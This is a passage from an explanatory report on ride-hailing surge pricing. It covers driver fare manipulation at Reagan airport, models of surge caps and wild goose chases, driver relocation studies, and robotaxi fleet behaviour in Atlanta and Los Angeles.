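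They calculated what each trip would cost without a surge, using Uber's rates per mile and per minute, and subtracted this from the estimate to get the surge fee. At Reagan on 4 June, the fee stayed high for about an hour and a half in the morning and three and a half hours in the late afternoon. Heavy traffic explains this well enough, since a car stuck in traffic can't take another passenger. But from 7 p.m. to 3 a.m., when the roads were clear, the fee repeatedly jumped to about $10 for around 20 minutes and then dropped back.

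To check whether arriving passengers could explain the evening surges, the researchers compared the total number of seats on landing planes with the surge fee. The correlation that evening was at most 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Uber's premium service, Uber Black, hardly surged at the airport that day. Together with the drivers' own account, these findings make a good case that changes in supply caused many of the evening surges at Reagan.

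To look for similar places, Schröder and colleagues needed to separate these jumps from ordinary changes in traffic. They divided each fare by its base cost and measured how much this ratio changed from one minute to the next. If traffic slowly thickens, the ratio barely moves, and most of the small changes come from rounding. If a $10 surge builds up over ten minutes on a trip with a base cost of $20, the ratio rises by 0.05 a minute.

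They set aside the minutes with no change and fitted two bell curves to the rest, both centred on zero. The narrow curve describes the slow changes, which at busy locations had a typical size of about 0.003. The wide curve describes the fast ones, with a typical size of about 0.05. Its width measures how strong a location's surges are, and its share of the data measures how much of the time the surge fee is moving.

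Johannesburg and Brussels airports had practically no surges, and San Francisco's were strong but rare. Surges were strong and frequent at Reagan, at locations in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai, and at two locations in New York City, where surges came especially in the evening.

This is a reasonable list of places to investigate, but it doesn't prove that drivers there were manipulating fares. The method measures only prices, and other things can make prices jump. All 12 train stations had fairly strong surges, and a train puts hundreds of people on the street at once. Los Angeles and Lisbon also met the statistical test in Schröder and colleagues' preprint, but the fares recorded there didn't show the strong, frequent surges that the test was meant to find. The locations didn't fall into clear groups, so any cut-off between normal and suspicious would be somewhat arbitrary.

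The pricing software could also cause swings on its own. Yu and colleagues cite work by Freund and van Ryzin in which software that switches between just two prices produces cycles in the number of available drivers. To an outsider, this instability might look much the same as drivers coordinating in a parking lot. Uber could tell the two apart by checking whether dozens of drivers in one place had logged off within the same minute.

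### Why capping the surge fee can backfire

Uber capped the surge fee at Reagan after the news reports, according to Schröder and colleagues, who say this is why the evening surges they recorded all reached the same height. The cap limited what drivers could gain, but the surges continued, so it had not removed the reason for them.

One explanation is that drivers can make up for a lower cap on the surge fee by taking more cars offline. In Schröder and colleagues' model with many drivers and high demand, the surge fee is the cap multiplied by the share of drivers who are offline. Suppose the drivers as a group would earn most with a surge fee of $12. If the cap is $40, 30% of them need to be offline to produce that fee. If a regulator cuts the cap to $20, 60% need to be offline, and the fare and the number of riders stay the same. Only a cap below $12 would lower the fare.

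A cap can also lead drivers to switch off when they otherwise wouldn't. The two-driver game above assumed that riders would pay any fare. Suppose instead that demand is 2 at the base fare of 1 and falls by 0.6 for every 1 that the fare rises. With a maximum surge of 3, a driver who switches off alone pushes the fare up to 2.5, which leaves only 1.1 riders. The online driver takes the first, and the offline driver earns 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. Staying online would earn 1, so both drivers stay online.

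If a regulator cuts the maximum surge to 0.5, a driver who switches off alone raises the fare only to 1.25, and 1.85 riders will pay it. The offline driver earns 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.06, slightly more than 1. If both switch off, each earns about 1.28, while a driver who came back early would earn only 1.25. So both switch off, and riders pay 1.5 instead of 1. The high maximum had protected riders because no driver could trigger it without losing most of the customers.

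Caps sometimes work. In the earlier game, where riders pay any fare, if demand is 1.2 and the maximum surge is 1, it is an equilibrium for both drivers to go offline, and each earns 1.2. If the maximum is cut to 0.5, both stay online, as the last row of the table shows. Whether a cap helps therefore depends on how busy the place is and how easily riders can go elsewhere, and both may change between 6 p.m. and midnight.

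Schröder and colleagues suggest changing those conditions directly. Shared rides would reduce the number of cars needed, and better public transport would give riders an alternative. Tripathy and colleagues propose a freeze period, which would stop drivers who switch off from coming back online for a set time. They find that a freeze of the right length can end the scheme at no direct cost to the company. At Reagan, where drivers were offline for only a minute or two, even a fairly short freeze might have been enough, though it would also inconvenience drivers who switched off to use the toilet.

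Raising fares more slowly would do less. Yu and colleagues point out that waiting offline can pay whenever the fare rises by more each minute than the driver's time is worth, which is about 33 cents at $20 an hour. Software that raised fares no faster than that would respond very slowly to a real shortage. Yu and colleagues prefer a minimum fare, one of several ways to override an automatic price.

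### When one operator owns every car

A robotaxi operator controls both the fare and the supply of cars, which different parties controlled at Reagan. Schröder and colleagues studied independent drivers, so applying their results to a single owner is an inference, though it takes only a few steps. There appears to be no documented case of a robotaxi operator withholding cars to raise fares.

In the last row of the two-driver table, the drivers faced a prisoner's dilemma that protected riders, because competition kept both drivers online. Someone who owned both cars wouldn't face that dilemma and would compare the totals instead: 1.2 with both online, 1.3 with one offline and 1.8 with both offline. The owner would take both cars offline, and wouldn't need to trust or persuade anybody.

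The 160-driver model shows the same thing on a larger scale. Schröder and colleagues calculate what would earn the drivers most as a group, if passengers would pay at most somewhere between $16 and $54 for the trip. Multiplying their figures up to an hour for all the cars gives:

| | All 160 cars online | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Cars offline | 0 | 91 |
| Fare | $16 | $27.14 |
| Rides an hour | 120 | about 85 |
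| Total fares an hour | $1,920 | about $2,300 |

Human drivers would struggle to sustain this because 57% of them would be earning nothing at any moment, so the drivers in the simulation took turns and produced only short surges. An operator would not have this problem, because it receives the money whichever car earns it. It would also save the running costs of about 35 rides an hour.

A single owner could set the fare at $27.14 without switching any cars off, and the extra cars would stand idle because fewer people would want them at that price. For that owner, withholding cars and charging a high price are the same decision, and companies make pricing decisions every day. Waymo's fares can vary with local availability, but that availability itself depends on how many cars Waymo keeps nearby.

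This would be harder to detect than the scheme at Reagan. When Schröder and colleagues simulated drivers who were willing to stay offline indefinitely, the fare settled near its most profitable level, so a test that looks for sudden jumps would find nothing. Counting parked cars wouldn't be conclusive either. In the model, the first 40 of the 91 offline cars have no effect on the fare because enough others are still waiting, and only the remaining 51 raise it.

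Price caps might work better on a single owner than on separate drivers. Suppose one operator owns both cars in the game where a cap backfired, and can choose any fare up to the maximum.

| | Maximum surge of 3 | Maximum surge of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate drivers | Fare 1, 2 riders | Fare 1.5, 1.7 riders |
| One owner of both cars | Fare 2.17, 1.3 riders | Fare 1.5, 1.7 riders |

The same cap raises the fare when the drivers are separate and lowers it when one company owns both cars. Without the cap, separate drivers compete the fare down to 1, while a single owner already charges the fare that suits it best. The game leaves out relocation, which a capped operator could still use.

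Competition limits what an operator can gain by withholding cars. In the 160-car model, ignoring running costs, the most profitable fare is about half the most any rider would pay. If a rival service or a good train line reduced that maximum from $54 to $32, the most profitable fare would be the $16 base fare, and the operator would gain nothing by withholding. A young company might also accept lower profits for a while to attract riders, as Yu and colleagues say Uber and Lyft did. The risk is greatest where one fleet has little competition, perhaps at an airport after the trains have stopped for the night.

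Lyft could threaten to close its drivers' accounts because its rules forbade what they were doing. A robotaxi operator that keeps its own cars parked is not breaking a platform's rules, and it may not be breaking any rule unless a city's permit forbids the practice. Electricity regulators, by contrast, have long watched for power plants that withhold supply.

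## Uber's surge pricing and the feedback between price, pickup time and movement

The drivers at Reagan raised the surge fee by faking a shortage. When a shortage is real, the fee can keep a ride-hailing fleet from becoming overloaded. An overloaded fleet spends so long driving to pickups that it carries fewer people than it would with less demand. Drivers also use the fee to decide where to go, but too many may come, or they may arrive too late or accept only the best trips.

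### How a busy fleet can carry fewer people

The economist Richard Arnott described this failure in 1996 but dismissed it as a theoretical curiosity. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, argue that it happens in practice. Their model starts by counting cars. Let *L* be the number of cars working, *O* the number that are idle, *τ* the average length of a trip in minutes, and *η*(*O*) the average time it takes to reach a rider when *O* cars are idle. Each ride occupies a car for *τ* + *η*(*O*) minutes, and *L* − *O* cars are busy, so

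trips per minute = (*L* − *O*) / (*τ* + *η*(*O*))

In an example with 100 cars and 15-minute trips, the pickup time is 30/√*O* minutes, where *O* is the number of idle cars. The formula uses a square root because quadrupling the number of idle cars in the same area halves the average distance to the nearest one.

| Idle cars | Average pickup time | Cars driving to a pickup | Cars carrying a rider | Trips per minute |
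|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 4 minutes | 9 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 36 | 5 minutes | 16 | 48 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 8 minutes | 29 | 56 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 48 | 48 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 66 | 33 | 2.2 |

The fleet serves about 2.2 trips per minute with either 58 idle cars and 4-minute pickups or 1 idle car and 30-minute pickups. In the second state, known as the wild goose chase, two-thirds of the cars are driving to pick up a rider, and riders wait more than seven times as long for no gain in trips. The fleet serves the most trips with about 15 idle cars. Below that number, dispatching another idle car reduces the number of trips because it makes every pickup longer.

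Taxis that people hail in the street don't have this problem. They have no pickup drive, so they serve (*L* − *O*)/*τ* trips per minute, a rate that always rises as fewer taxis stand idle.

Castillo and colleagues derive a test from the formula. It uses a fleet's slack, which is the number of idle cars divided by the number driving to pickups. A fleet is in a wild goose chase when its slack is lower than the percentage by which pickup times fall when the number of idle cars rises by 1%. In the example that figure is 0.5, so a wild goose chase starts when there is less than one idle car for every two driving to pickups. For Manhattan, they put the threshold between 0.25 and 0.5. An overseer could run this test with the two counts and a record of pickup times.

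### How a higher fare can mean more rides

Demand determines which of these states the fleet ends up in. Suppose that 5.2 riders a minute would take a car at the usual fare if it came immediately, and that each extra minute of waiting deters another 0.1 riders a minute. The app accepts every request and sends the nearest idle car. Requests and trips then match only when the pickup time is 30 minutes, a wait that deters 3 of the 5.2 riders.

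| Riders per minute who would take an immediate car | Average pickup time | Trips per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 (usual fare) | 30 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4.5 (higher fare) | 8 minutes | 3.7 |
| 3.7 (still higher fare) | 5 minutes | 3.2 |

A fare that deters 0.7 riders a minute lets the fleet serve 1.5 more riders a minute. Raising the fare further shortens pickup times but reduces the number of trips, although the operator may still make more money.

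In the example, all 100 drivers keep working. Real drivers can leave, and in the bad state each completes only 1.3 rides an hour, compared with 2.2 in the middle row. As some go home, idle cars become scarcer and pickups even longer. Castillo and colleagues prove that in a wild goose chase a higher price always increases trips, drivers' earnings and the platform's revenue. Riders as a group may gain or lose, depending on whether the shorter wait is worth the higher fare to them.

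Instead of using surge pricing, the operator in the example could keep the usual fare and turn riders away whenever fewer than 15 cars were idle. It would serve the same 3.7 trips a minute and refuse about one rider in six. The higher fare excludes the people least willing to pay, who may simply be poorer, while refusals exclude people at random. Refusing only distant riders would prevent the most wasteful pickups, and Uber already has a pickup limit of roughly 20 minutes for extreme cases. Its managers told Castillo and colleagues that they didn't want to rely on tighter limits because riders like seeing a car assigned to them immediately.

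Better matching also helps. An operator can assign a car that is about to finish a trip nearby, or swap two cars that are heading for each other's neighbourhoods. Azagirre and colleagues suggest that when an airport is short of cars, Lyft could speed up matching for riders going there. In *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the published version of the research, Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2025) conclude that some changes to matching can prevent wild goose chases but that surge pricing performs better.

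### Evidence from Manhattan

Castillo and colleagues tested the theory on Uber's Manhattan data from December 2016 to February 2017, divided into half-hour periods. They sorted the periods into five groups by how many drivers were working and compared pickup times with completed trips within each group. Trips rose with pickup time up to about five minutes and then fell, as the formula predicts. The fall was clearest when few drivers were working.

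Slack was below 0.5 in 11.4% of the periods and below 0.25 in 1.4%. As it approached 0.5, pickup times rose sharply and more riders cancelled. Some of this is true by arithmetic, because having few idle cars is almost the same as having long pickup times. The better evidence is that service worsened suddenly near a threshold the researchers had derived separately. Surge fees rose most steeply only once slack was below 0.3, so the researchers suggest that Uber should react more strongly before then.

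They then used the data to estimate how different prices would affect welfare, the total benefit to riders, drivers and the company. Setting prices 30% above the best level reduced welfare by less than 4%, but setting them 30% below it reduced welfare by 41%. A company that had to charge one price all week would therefore choose a high one. In the model, the best single price was higher than the best surge price in all but seven of the week's daytime and evening hours, so on these figures a ban on surge pricing would raise most fares.

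That conclusion assumes the company wants to maximise welfare. If riders are as insensitive to price as one study of short surges suggests, the revenue-maximising price is 130% above the welfare-maximising price, and charging it would reduce welfare by 28%. If riders are twice as sensitive, which Castillo and colleagues consider more realistic for lasting price changes, the two prices are close. The research supports letting fares rise enough to keep some cars idle. It gives weaker support for letting the company decide how much they rise, and Knoepfle worked for Uber.

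### When the response overshoots

A higher fare affects riders as soon as they see it, but drivers need time to cross town. Let *x*(*t*) be the number of cars a district lacks at step *t*, with a negative number meaning too many. If cars arrive within one step, and *g* is the gain, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *g*) × *x*(*t*)

The imbalance settles for any gain between 0 and 2. If the cars that arrive are responding to the shortage one step earlier, then

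*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *g* × *x*(*t* − 1)

and it settles only if the gain is below 1. In the table, the district is balanced until it suddenly lacks ten cars.

| Step | No lag, gain 1.2 | One-step lag, gain 1.2 | One-step lag, gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 19.1 | −1.3 |

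With a gain of 1.2 and no lag, the shortage is almost gone after two steps. With the lag, twelve cars arrive at step 2 and twelve more at step 3, because the second twelve set out when the district was still ten cars short. Cars then leave because of the surplus, and by step 6 the shortage is nearly twice its original size. A gain of 0.5 avoids this, but the shortage takes a step longer to clear.

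These equations illustrate why delay matters, but nobody has fitted them to a real city. *Flow Equilibria via Online Surge Pricing* (Shultz, 2018) proves a more reassuring result for drivers who, unlike the lagged drivers in the table, can move within the same step. If no more than 10% of demand shifts between places from one step to the next, on average, then surge prices that match supply to current demand achieve at least 90% of the best possible outcome.

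Preventing a wild goose chase requires a strong, early reaction to a shortage, but the lag makes a mild reaction safer. An operator can do both by setting fares separately from drivers' pay. It could raise fares sharply, which cuts requests at once, and offer drivers a smaller or more gradual increase so that too many don't set off.

### Do drivers chase surges?

Uber shows its drivers a heatmap of the places where surge fees are high. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) studied an outage that hid this map from some drivers in ten large cities. By comparing them with drivers who could still see it, the study estimated that the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to go. Seeing the map also increased drivers' revenue from surged trips by up to 70%. This is the best evidence that drivers follow surges, because drivers did not choose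 whether the outage hid the map from them. The increase in revenue also counts against severe overshooting in those cities. If the map had regularly led drivers to places that were already full, their revenue from surged trips should have fallen.

Al-Chanati and Iyer (2021), in *What Drives the Efficiency in Ridesharing Markets?*, found signs of chasing at RideAustin, a non-profit service that operated in Austin, Texas, while Uber and Lyft were absent. Drivers who had been free for several minutes were closer to their next rider if that ride was surged, which suggests that they had moved toward the surge. The data recorded drivers' locations only when they received a request, so the researchers had to infer the route. They also found that surge pricing mattered mainly because it led more drivers to start work late at night. In their model, removing it made riders 4% better off in the afternoon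 and 65% worse off at night.

Surge pricing has less effect on drivers who are farther away, so it keeps drivers in an area more easily than it attracts them from elsewhere. In *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, Ashkrof, Correia and Cats (2022) presented 576 American drivers with hypothetical choices and found that surge fees attracted them but a long drive put them off. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) estimates that a $16 increase in the surge fee where a driver already is raises the share who keep working by 19%, compared with 10% if the increase is in a nearby neighbourhood.

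Some drivers have good reason to ignore surge pricing. Most surges in an outside audit of Uber lasted less than ten minutes, according to Money's *Uber's Surge Pricing Doesn't Work the Way It's Supposed To, Says Report*, so a driver 15 minutes away would often arrive after the extra pay had ended. Even when more drivers do appear during a surge, the higher price may not be the cause. Business Insider describes a study of a concert where more drivers appeared once surge pricing began, but they may have come because they knew when the concert would end.

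### Making one district worse to supply another

A surge fee in one place can also take drivers away from somewhere else. *Surge Pricing and Its Spatial Supply Response* (Besbes, Castro and Lobel, 2021) shows that a platform may do this deliberately. Suppose a driver expects to make $20 in the next hour in a quiet district. Downtown would pay $26, but getting there costs $8 in fuel and time, so the driver stays. The platform could raise downtown pay above $28, but if pay is a fixed share of the fare, fares would rise too and put off riders. It could instead push earnings in the quiet district below $18, which loses little commission if few people ride there.

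In the model, the city is a line, and demand surges at its centre. The platform sets a price at every point and takes a fixed share of revenue. Drivers then go wherever they expect to earn most after the cost of the drive, taking into account how many others will be there. The number of drivers doesn't change.

The policy that earns the platform most raises the price at the centre and also sets prices in a ring farther out so high that nobody there books a ride, which leaves drivers with no reason to stay. Drivers at the outer edge of the ring could head away from the centre, so the platform makes the next stretch of road unattractive as well. It does this partly with prices that shut down demand and partly because some drivers still move outward, away from the shortage, and crowd the area beyond.

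In one of Besbes and colleagues' examples, the city centre is at 0, the edge is at 1, and drivers earned 0.27 everywhere before the surge. Raising only the central price draws drivers from as far out as 0.38, while the full policy draws them from as far as 0.46 and brings 19% more of them to the centre. Under the full policy, drivers who started within 0.35 of the centre are better off than before, but those between 0.35 and 0.57 are worse off. A driver at 0.46 earns 0.16, about 40% less than before. Across their examples, the full policy could raise revenue in the affected area by more than 10%.

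Residents of the ring lose their service so that the platform can move drivers elsewhere. A very high fare and no cars would look like an ordinary shortage to an overseer who looked only at that district. But this is a theoretical result about a company that cares only about short-term revenue, and the studies of drivers' movements described above don't show that any company cuts off service this way. Real drivers could also log off, which would limit how far a platform could push down their earnings.

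### Multiplying the fare or adding to it

Uber used to pay drivers for surged trips by multiplying the normal rate, so a 1.6 on the heatmap meant 60% more for any trip from that area. It later switched to adding a sum, such as $7.80, that is the same for most trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) explains why multiplying encourages drivers to turn down short trips. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California, and the research informed Uber's new design.

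A driver's rate depends on when the trip begins. If a surge ends halfway through a long trip, the driver still gets the surge rate for all of it. A driver who takes a short trip may not get another at the surge rate before the surge ends. Garg and Nazerzadeh quote a driver who wrote "I thoroughly dislike short trips", especially when a surge was fading.

To see the size of the incentive, suppose that normal pay is 50 cents a minute, a surge doubles it, and the surge will end in under ten minutes. The driver can take a 10-minute trip now or refuse it and get a 40-minute trip in five minutes. After the short trip, the driver would work at normal pay. If the surge instead adds a fixed amount to each trip, the driver gets $12.50 extra for either one, which costs the platform the same overall as doubling pay if short and long trips are equally common.

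| Earnings over 45 minutes | Fare doubled | $12.50 added |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short trip, then work at normal pay | $10 + $17.50 = $27.50 | $17.50 + $17.50 = $35 |
| Refuse it and take the long trip | $40 | $32.50 |

If the surge doubles pay, refusing the short trip earns the driver $12.50 more. Refusing still earns more on average if the long trip is uncertain, as long as its chance of appearing is above 37.5% and the driver can otherwise get normal work. If the surge adds a sum instead, accepting the short trip is better even when the long one is certain. Refusals hurt riders, who wait longer, and other drivers, who get the trips that more calculating drivers have turned down.

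Garg and Nazerzadeh also work out a payment under which a driver always earns most by accepting every trip during a surge:

payment = *m* × trip length + *z* × *q*

Here *m* and *z* are constants, and *q* is the chance that the surge will be over when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and return after an hour, *q* is 45% for a 10-minute trip, 65% for a 20-minute trip and 79% for an hour-long one. Because *q* rises quickly and then levels off, the second term is close to a fixed sum for all but short trips. Adding a fixed sum is therefore a good approximation, and it is easy to show on a map.

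Adding a sum to the fare isn't always better than multiplying it. When a surge lasts all evening, a driver who takes a short trip can still get another surged trip afterwards. Multiplying the fare then works well, while adding a sum can make long trips not worth taking. Outside surges, a driver may refuse a long trip to stay free for the next surge, and if surges pay enough, no payment scheme in the model can prevent this. An added sum also doesn't stop drivers from switching off their apps together, as they did at Reagan airport.

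To test the idea on real trips, Garg and Nazerzadeh used records of 503,383 RideAustin rides from early 2017, when the company's surge pricing multiplied fares. They compared the earnings of each driver who accepted a trip with those of another who was free nearby, over the next 90 minutes. As the surge multiplier rose, long trips became more valuable to drivers but short ones didn't. Even in strong surges, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip. The researchers then recalculated drivers' pay with an added sum instead of a multiplier, keeping total pay at each surge level the same. Trips of all lengths became more valuable as the surge grew, and short trips in strong surges gained about $15 an hour. The researchers assumed that drivers would have behaved the same way, so the recalculation shows how incentives would change but not how many more trips drivers would accept.

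### When the cars obey the operator

The wild goose chase can happen to robotaxis too, because a car 30 minutes from its next rider is unavailable whether or not a person is driving it. The collapse should be less severe than on Uber, since an operator's cars won't go home when earnings fall. The operator also loses money during a wild goose chase and can avoid one by raising fares, refusing distant requests or holding some cars in reserve. Idle robotaxis at a busy time therefore aren't necessarily evidence of withholding. In the 100-car example, the fleet serves the most people when 15 cars are idle, but with 58 idle it could serve many more.

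Overshooting is harder to avoid with human drivers because they can't see how many others are heading to the same surge area. An operator can count the cars it has already sent, but not a rival's. Late data could also still cause swings.

Besbes and colleagues' result depends on drivers being able to choose where they go. An operator that wants a robotaxi downtown can send it there without shutting down demand in the district it is leaving. The operator may still leave that district without service because other places are more profitable, but it gains nothing by also shutting down demand in the districts beyond. A platform that uses both robotaxis and human drivers, as Uber does, still has an incentive to shut down demand in some districts to move its human drivers.

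Robotaxis won't refuse trips to increase their own pay, so whether a surge multiplies the fare or adds to it no longer matters for wages. A short trip during a surge still has a cost, which the operator now bears. If its fares rise in proportion to distance, software that maximises profit could learn to favour long trips by giving people who want short ones higher quotes or longer waits. Uber can see when a driver turns down a request, but a robotaxi operator might favour long trips without ever refusing a short one. An overseer would therefore need to compare prices and waiting times for short and long trips requested at the same place and time.

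## Robotaxi fleets and where they wait

An operator that owns its cars can send an empty one anywhere, and the people who live there may never ride in it. In May and June 2026, residents of Atlanta and Los Angeles complained about empty Waymo cars circling or parking on their streets. Operators publish little about how their software decides where to send empty cars, so most of the evidence comes from residents, reporters and state filings.

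### The fleets in late 2026

By October 2026, Waymo ran robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas and was preparing to open in about a dozen more cities (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Late that month, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It reportedly wanted to double its fleet to 8,000 cars by the end of the year (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

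Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes for each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's estimates from around the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin and 200 in Atlanta. On these figures, Los Angeles had about five times as many cars per square kilometre as Phoenix. If the same share of cars were idle in both cities, the nearest idle car would typically be less than half as far away in Los Angeles as in Phoenix.

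Other fleets are much smaller. Tesla had 42 robotaxis in Texas in June, compared with Waymo's 577 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Zoox, which Amazon owns, planned to start charging riders in Las Vegas in August. In November it began driving in northwest Atlanta without offering public rides (CBS News, *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*).

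### Fares and paid priority

In Atlanta and Austin, people book Waymo cars through Uber's app, not Waymo's. According to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026), a Waymo costs riders the same as the UberX or other ride they requested, and anyone who declines the robotaxi gets a human driver at the same price.

The fare for a driverless car in Atlanta depends partly on what human drivers do. If they all switched off their apps to raise fares, as drivers did at Reagan airport, any surge fee would presumably apply to Waymo rides too. But the Waymo cars would stay online, so the shortage would be smaller and the drivers would gain less.

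Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* reports a simpler formula from Zoox. Riders pay a base fare plus an amount for time and distance along the best route, and they don't pay more if the car takes a longer one. Zoox expected its prices to be similar to those of "comfort" rides on other apps, which usually cost 20% to 40% more than standard rides. Zoox's description doesn't mention demand, but it doesn't rule out higher prices at busy times.

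In 2018, Templeton predicted in *Surges and fleets, and whether your robotaxi ride will be cheap* that robotaxi fares would vary little. The whole fleet would usually be available, and a company short of cars couldn't charge much more while its rivals had cars to spare. Waymo does raise fares at busy times, though it hasn't published by how much. In most cities, the competition Templeton expected has hardly begun.

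Waymo also sells priority through its Premier subscription, which Popa describes. The subscription costs $29.99 a month and is open by invitation in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Subscribers get priority when the software matches cars with riders, up to five free cancellations a month, and 10% of each fare back as credit. Someone who spends $300 a month on rides earns enough credit to cover the fee.

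If a Premier subscriber and another rider on the same block request the last idle car at the same moment and get the same quote, the subscriber gets the car and the other rider waits for the next one. An overseer who compared only fares would miss this difference. How much longer other riders wait because of Premier isn't public.

### What operators disclose about empty driving

The best data on empty driving come from California. Hubbard reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles there from July to September 2026, 18% more than in the previous quarter, while its rides fell by 3%. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. These figures imply that about 4.4 million of the 5.1 million extra miles were empty. Miles with no ride assigned, which exclude drives to a pickup, rose by 50%.

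Hubbard suggests three reasons. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, some cars may have been used to prepare for new areas, and others may have been poorly placed while Waymo gradually returned to the freeways after a pause. The public data can't show which mattered most. They omit trip counts for each census tract, and even those counts wouldn't show where empty cars waited.

| | Documented | Inferred or unknown |
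|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | About 4,000 Waymo cars in October 2026 | Numbers in each city, which are Bloomberg's estimates |
| Fares | Waymo's vary with demand; on Uber, a Waymo costs the same as the ride requested | How far Waymo's fares rise, and what kind of software sets them |
| Paid priority | Premier subscribers get priority in matching | How much longer everyone else waits |
| Waiting places | Waymo stages cars near demand and parks them on streets between trips | How the software chooses a street, and whether it limits the number of cars there |
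| Empty driving | Its share of Waymo's miles in California | How much of it is rebalancing, and in which neighbourhoods |

### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta, told the local station WSB-TV that they had first seen Waymo cars there about two months earlier, and that large groups had been coming for a couple of weeks, usually early in the morning. The empty cars drove in, turned around at the end and left without picking anyone up. One neighbour thought that 50 had come through between 6 and 7 the previous morning.

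A resident then put a child-shaped warning sign in the street. It kept the cars out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them got stuck trying to turn around. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, which relays a CBS News report, puts the backup at a dozen or more cars. It also mentions a resident's video of cars speeding and a complaint that neighbours had "almost lost pets".

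The count of 50 is a neighbour's estimate and may include the same cars more than once. Thirteen cars passing four times each would give about the same count. Fifty different cars would have been as much as a quarter of Waymo's Atlanta fleet, by Bloomberg's later estimate. The residents' videos do show a large group. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes more than a dozen cars driving in and back out. WSB-TV's reporter saw only one car, with someone in the driver's seat, but was there around mid-morning, after the busiest time.

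Residents said Waymo didn't respond when they contacted it, so they also tried their city council member, other representatives and the Georgia Department of Transportation. Waymo told WSB-TV it had "already addressed this routing behavior". In a statement to ABC News, reported in Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026), Waymo added that it had done so with its "fleet partner". It isn't clear whether Waymo or the partner noticed the loops before residents complained. Each trip may have looked normal on its own, but a count of empty cars per street per hour would have revealed the pattern.

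The cause is still unknown. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in certain busy areas to respond quickly to demand, but it didn't say why they had gone to Battleview Drive or how many had. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Safety Concerns in Atlanta Neighborhood*, attributes the incident to a "routing glitch", but AI software wrote that summary from news coverage, so it isn't independent evidence.

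### Who decides where the car goes

Waymo (2024) announced that Uber would "manage and dispatch" the fleet in Austin and Atlanta and handle cleaning, repairs and depots. Waymo would remain responsible for the driving system, roadside assistance and some rider support. In one Texas city, a contractor, Avomo, cleans, inspects, charges and maintains the cars, according to Fox Business' *Uber offering driverless rides in major Texas city*.

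Uber's software helps decide where driverless cars on its platform wait, so under this division of work it probably picked the waiting places, and Waymo's software probably picked the streets the cars took to get there. But neither company has confirmed that Uber's software sent cars to Battleview Drive, and Waymo's statement didn't name the fleet partner.

The right repair depends on which part failed:

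- If the software had set a waiting place at the end of the street, whoever dispatches the cars would need to move it.
- If the cars were heading somewhere else and Waymo's map wrongly showed a through road, Waymo would need to correct the map.
- If the cars had found nowhere to park and kept driving, the two companies would need to agree on what an empty car should do next.

A list of the cars' destinations that morning would probably narrow this down within minutes, but the residents couldn't see one. They complained to the company whose name was on the cars, which may not have chosen where the cars went.

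Public officials had few ways to step in. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that California has adopted rules that let police cite the operators of driverless cars, and that Los Angeles officials support penalties for robotaxis that block traffic or emergency services. Such rules suit a car that breaks a traffic law or obstructs others. Even if Georgia had them, they would have helped less on Battleview Drive, where the main complaint was the number of cars.

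### Westchester's free parking

ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) describes Waymo cars parking in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport. Chuck Hudson, a resident, said the cars began stopping outside his house in May, six to twelve times a day and sometimes at 1 or 2 a.m. Their headlights shone through his windows, and he could hear their reversing alarms from bed. His security camera recorded several of them trying to park in the same space. Another resident said that travellers looking for free airport parking had already made spaces scarce. A third wasn't bothered and said the cars were "usually" in and out.

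Waymo intended this behavior, unlike the loops in Atlanta. The company said its cars park between trips "to reduce congestion and conserve energy" and to reach riders faster. City Councilmember Traci Park said the practice broke city law. After Hudson complained to Waymo and to Park, the cars stopped waiting on his block, but he said they still waited on nearby streets. Park later said Waymo had agreed to stop staging cars anywhere in Westchester.

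Hudson's experience shows the weakness of handling complaints one block at a time. If the software still predicts requests from the area, a ban on one block may move the cars to the next. A ban on the whole neighbourhood avoids this but makes some riders wait longer, and those riders are less likely to know whom to call.

### The case for waiting near riders

Waymo also told ABC7 Los Angeles that studies show on-street staging reduces empty miles. An example supports this. Suppose a car drops off a passenger in a residential area, and the next request comes 40 minutes later from a mile away. The nearest depot is four miles from both places. The car averages 20 miles an hour when driving between places and 12 when circling.

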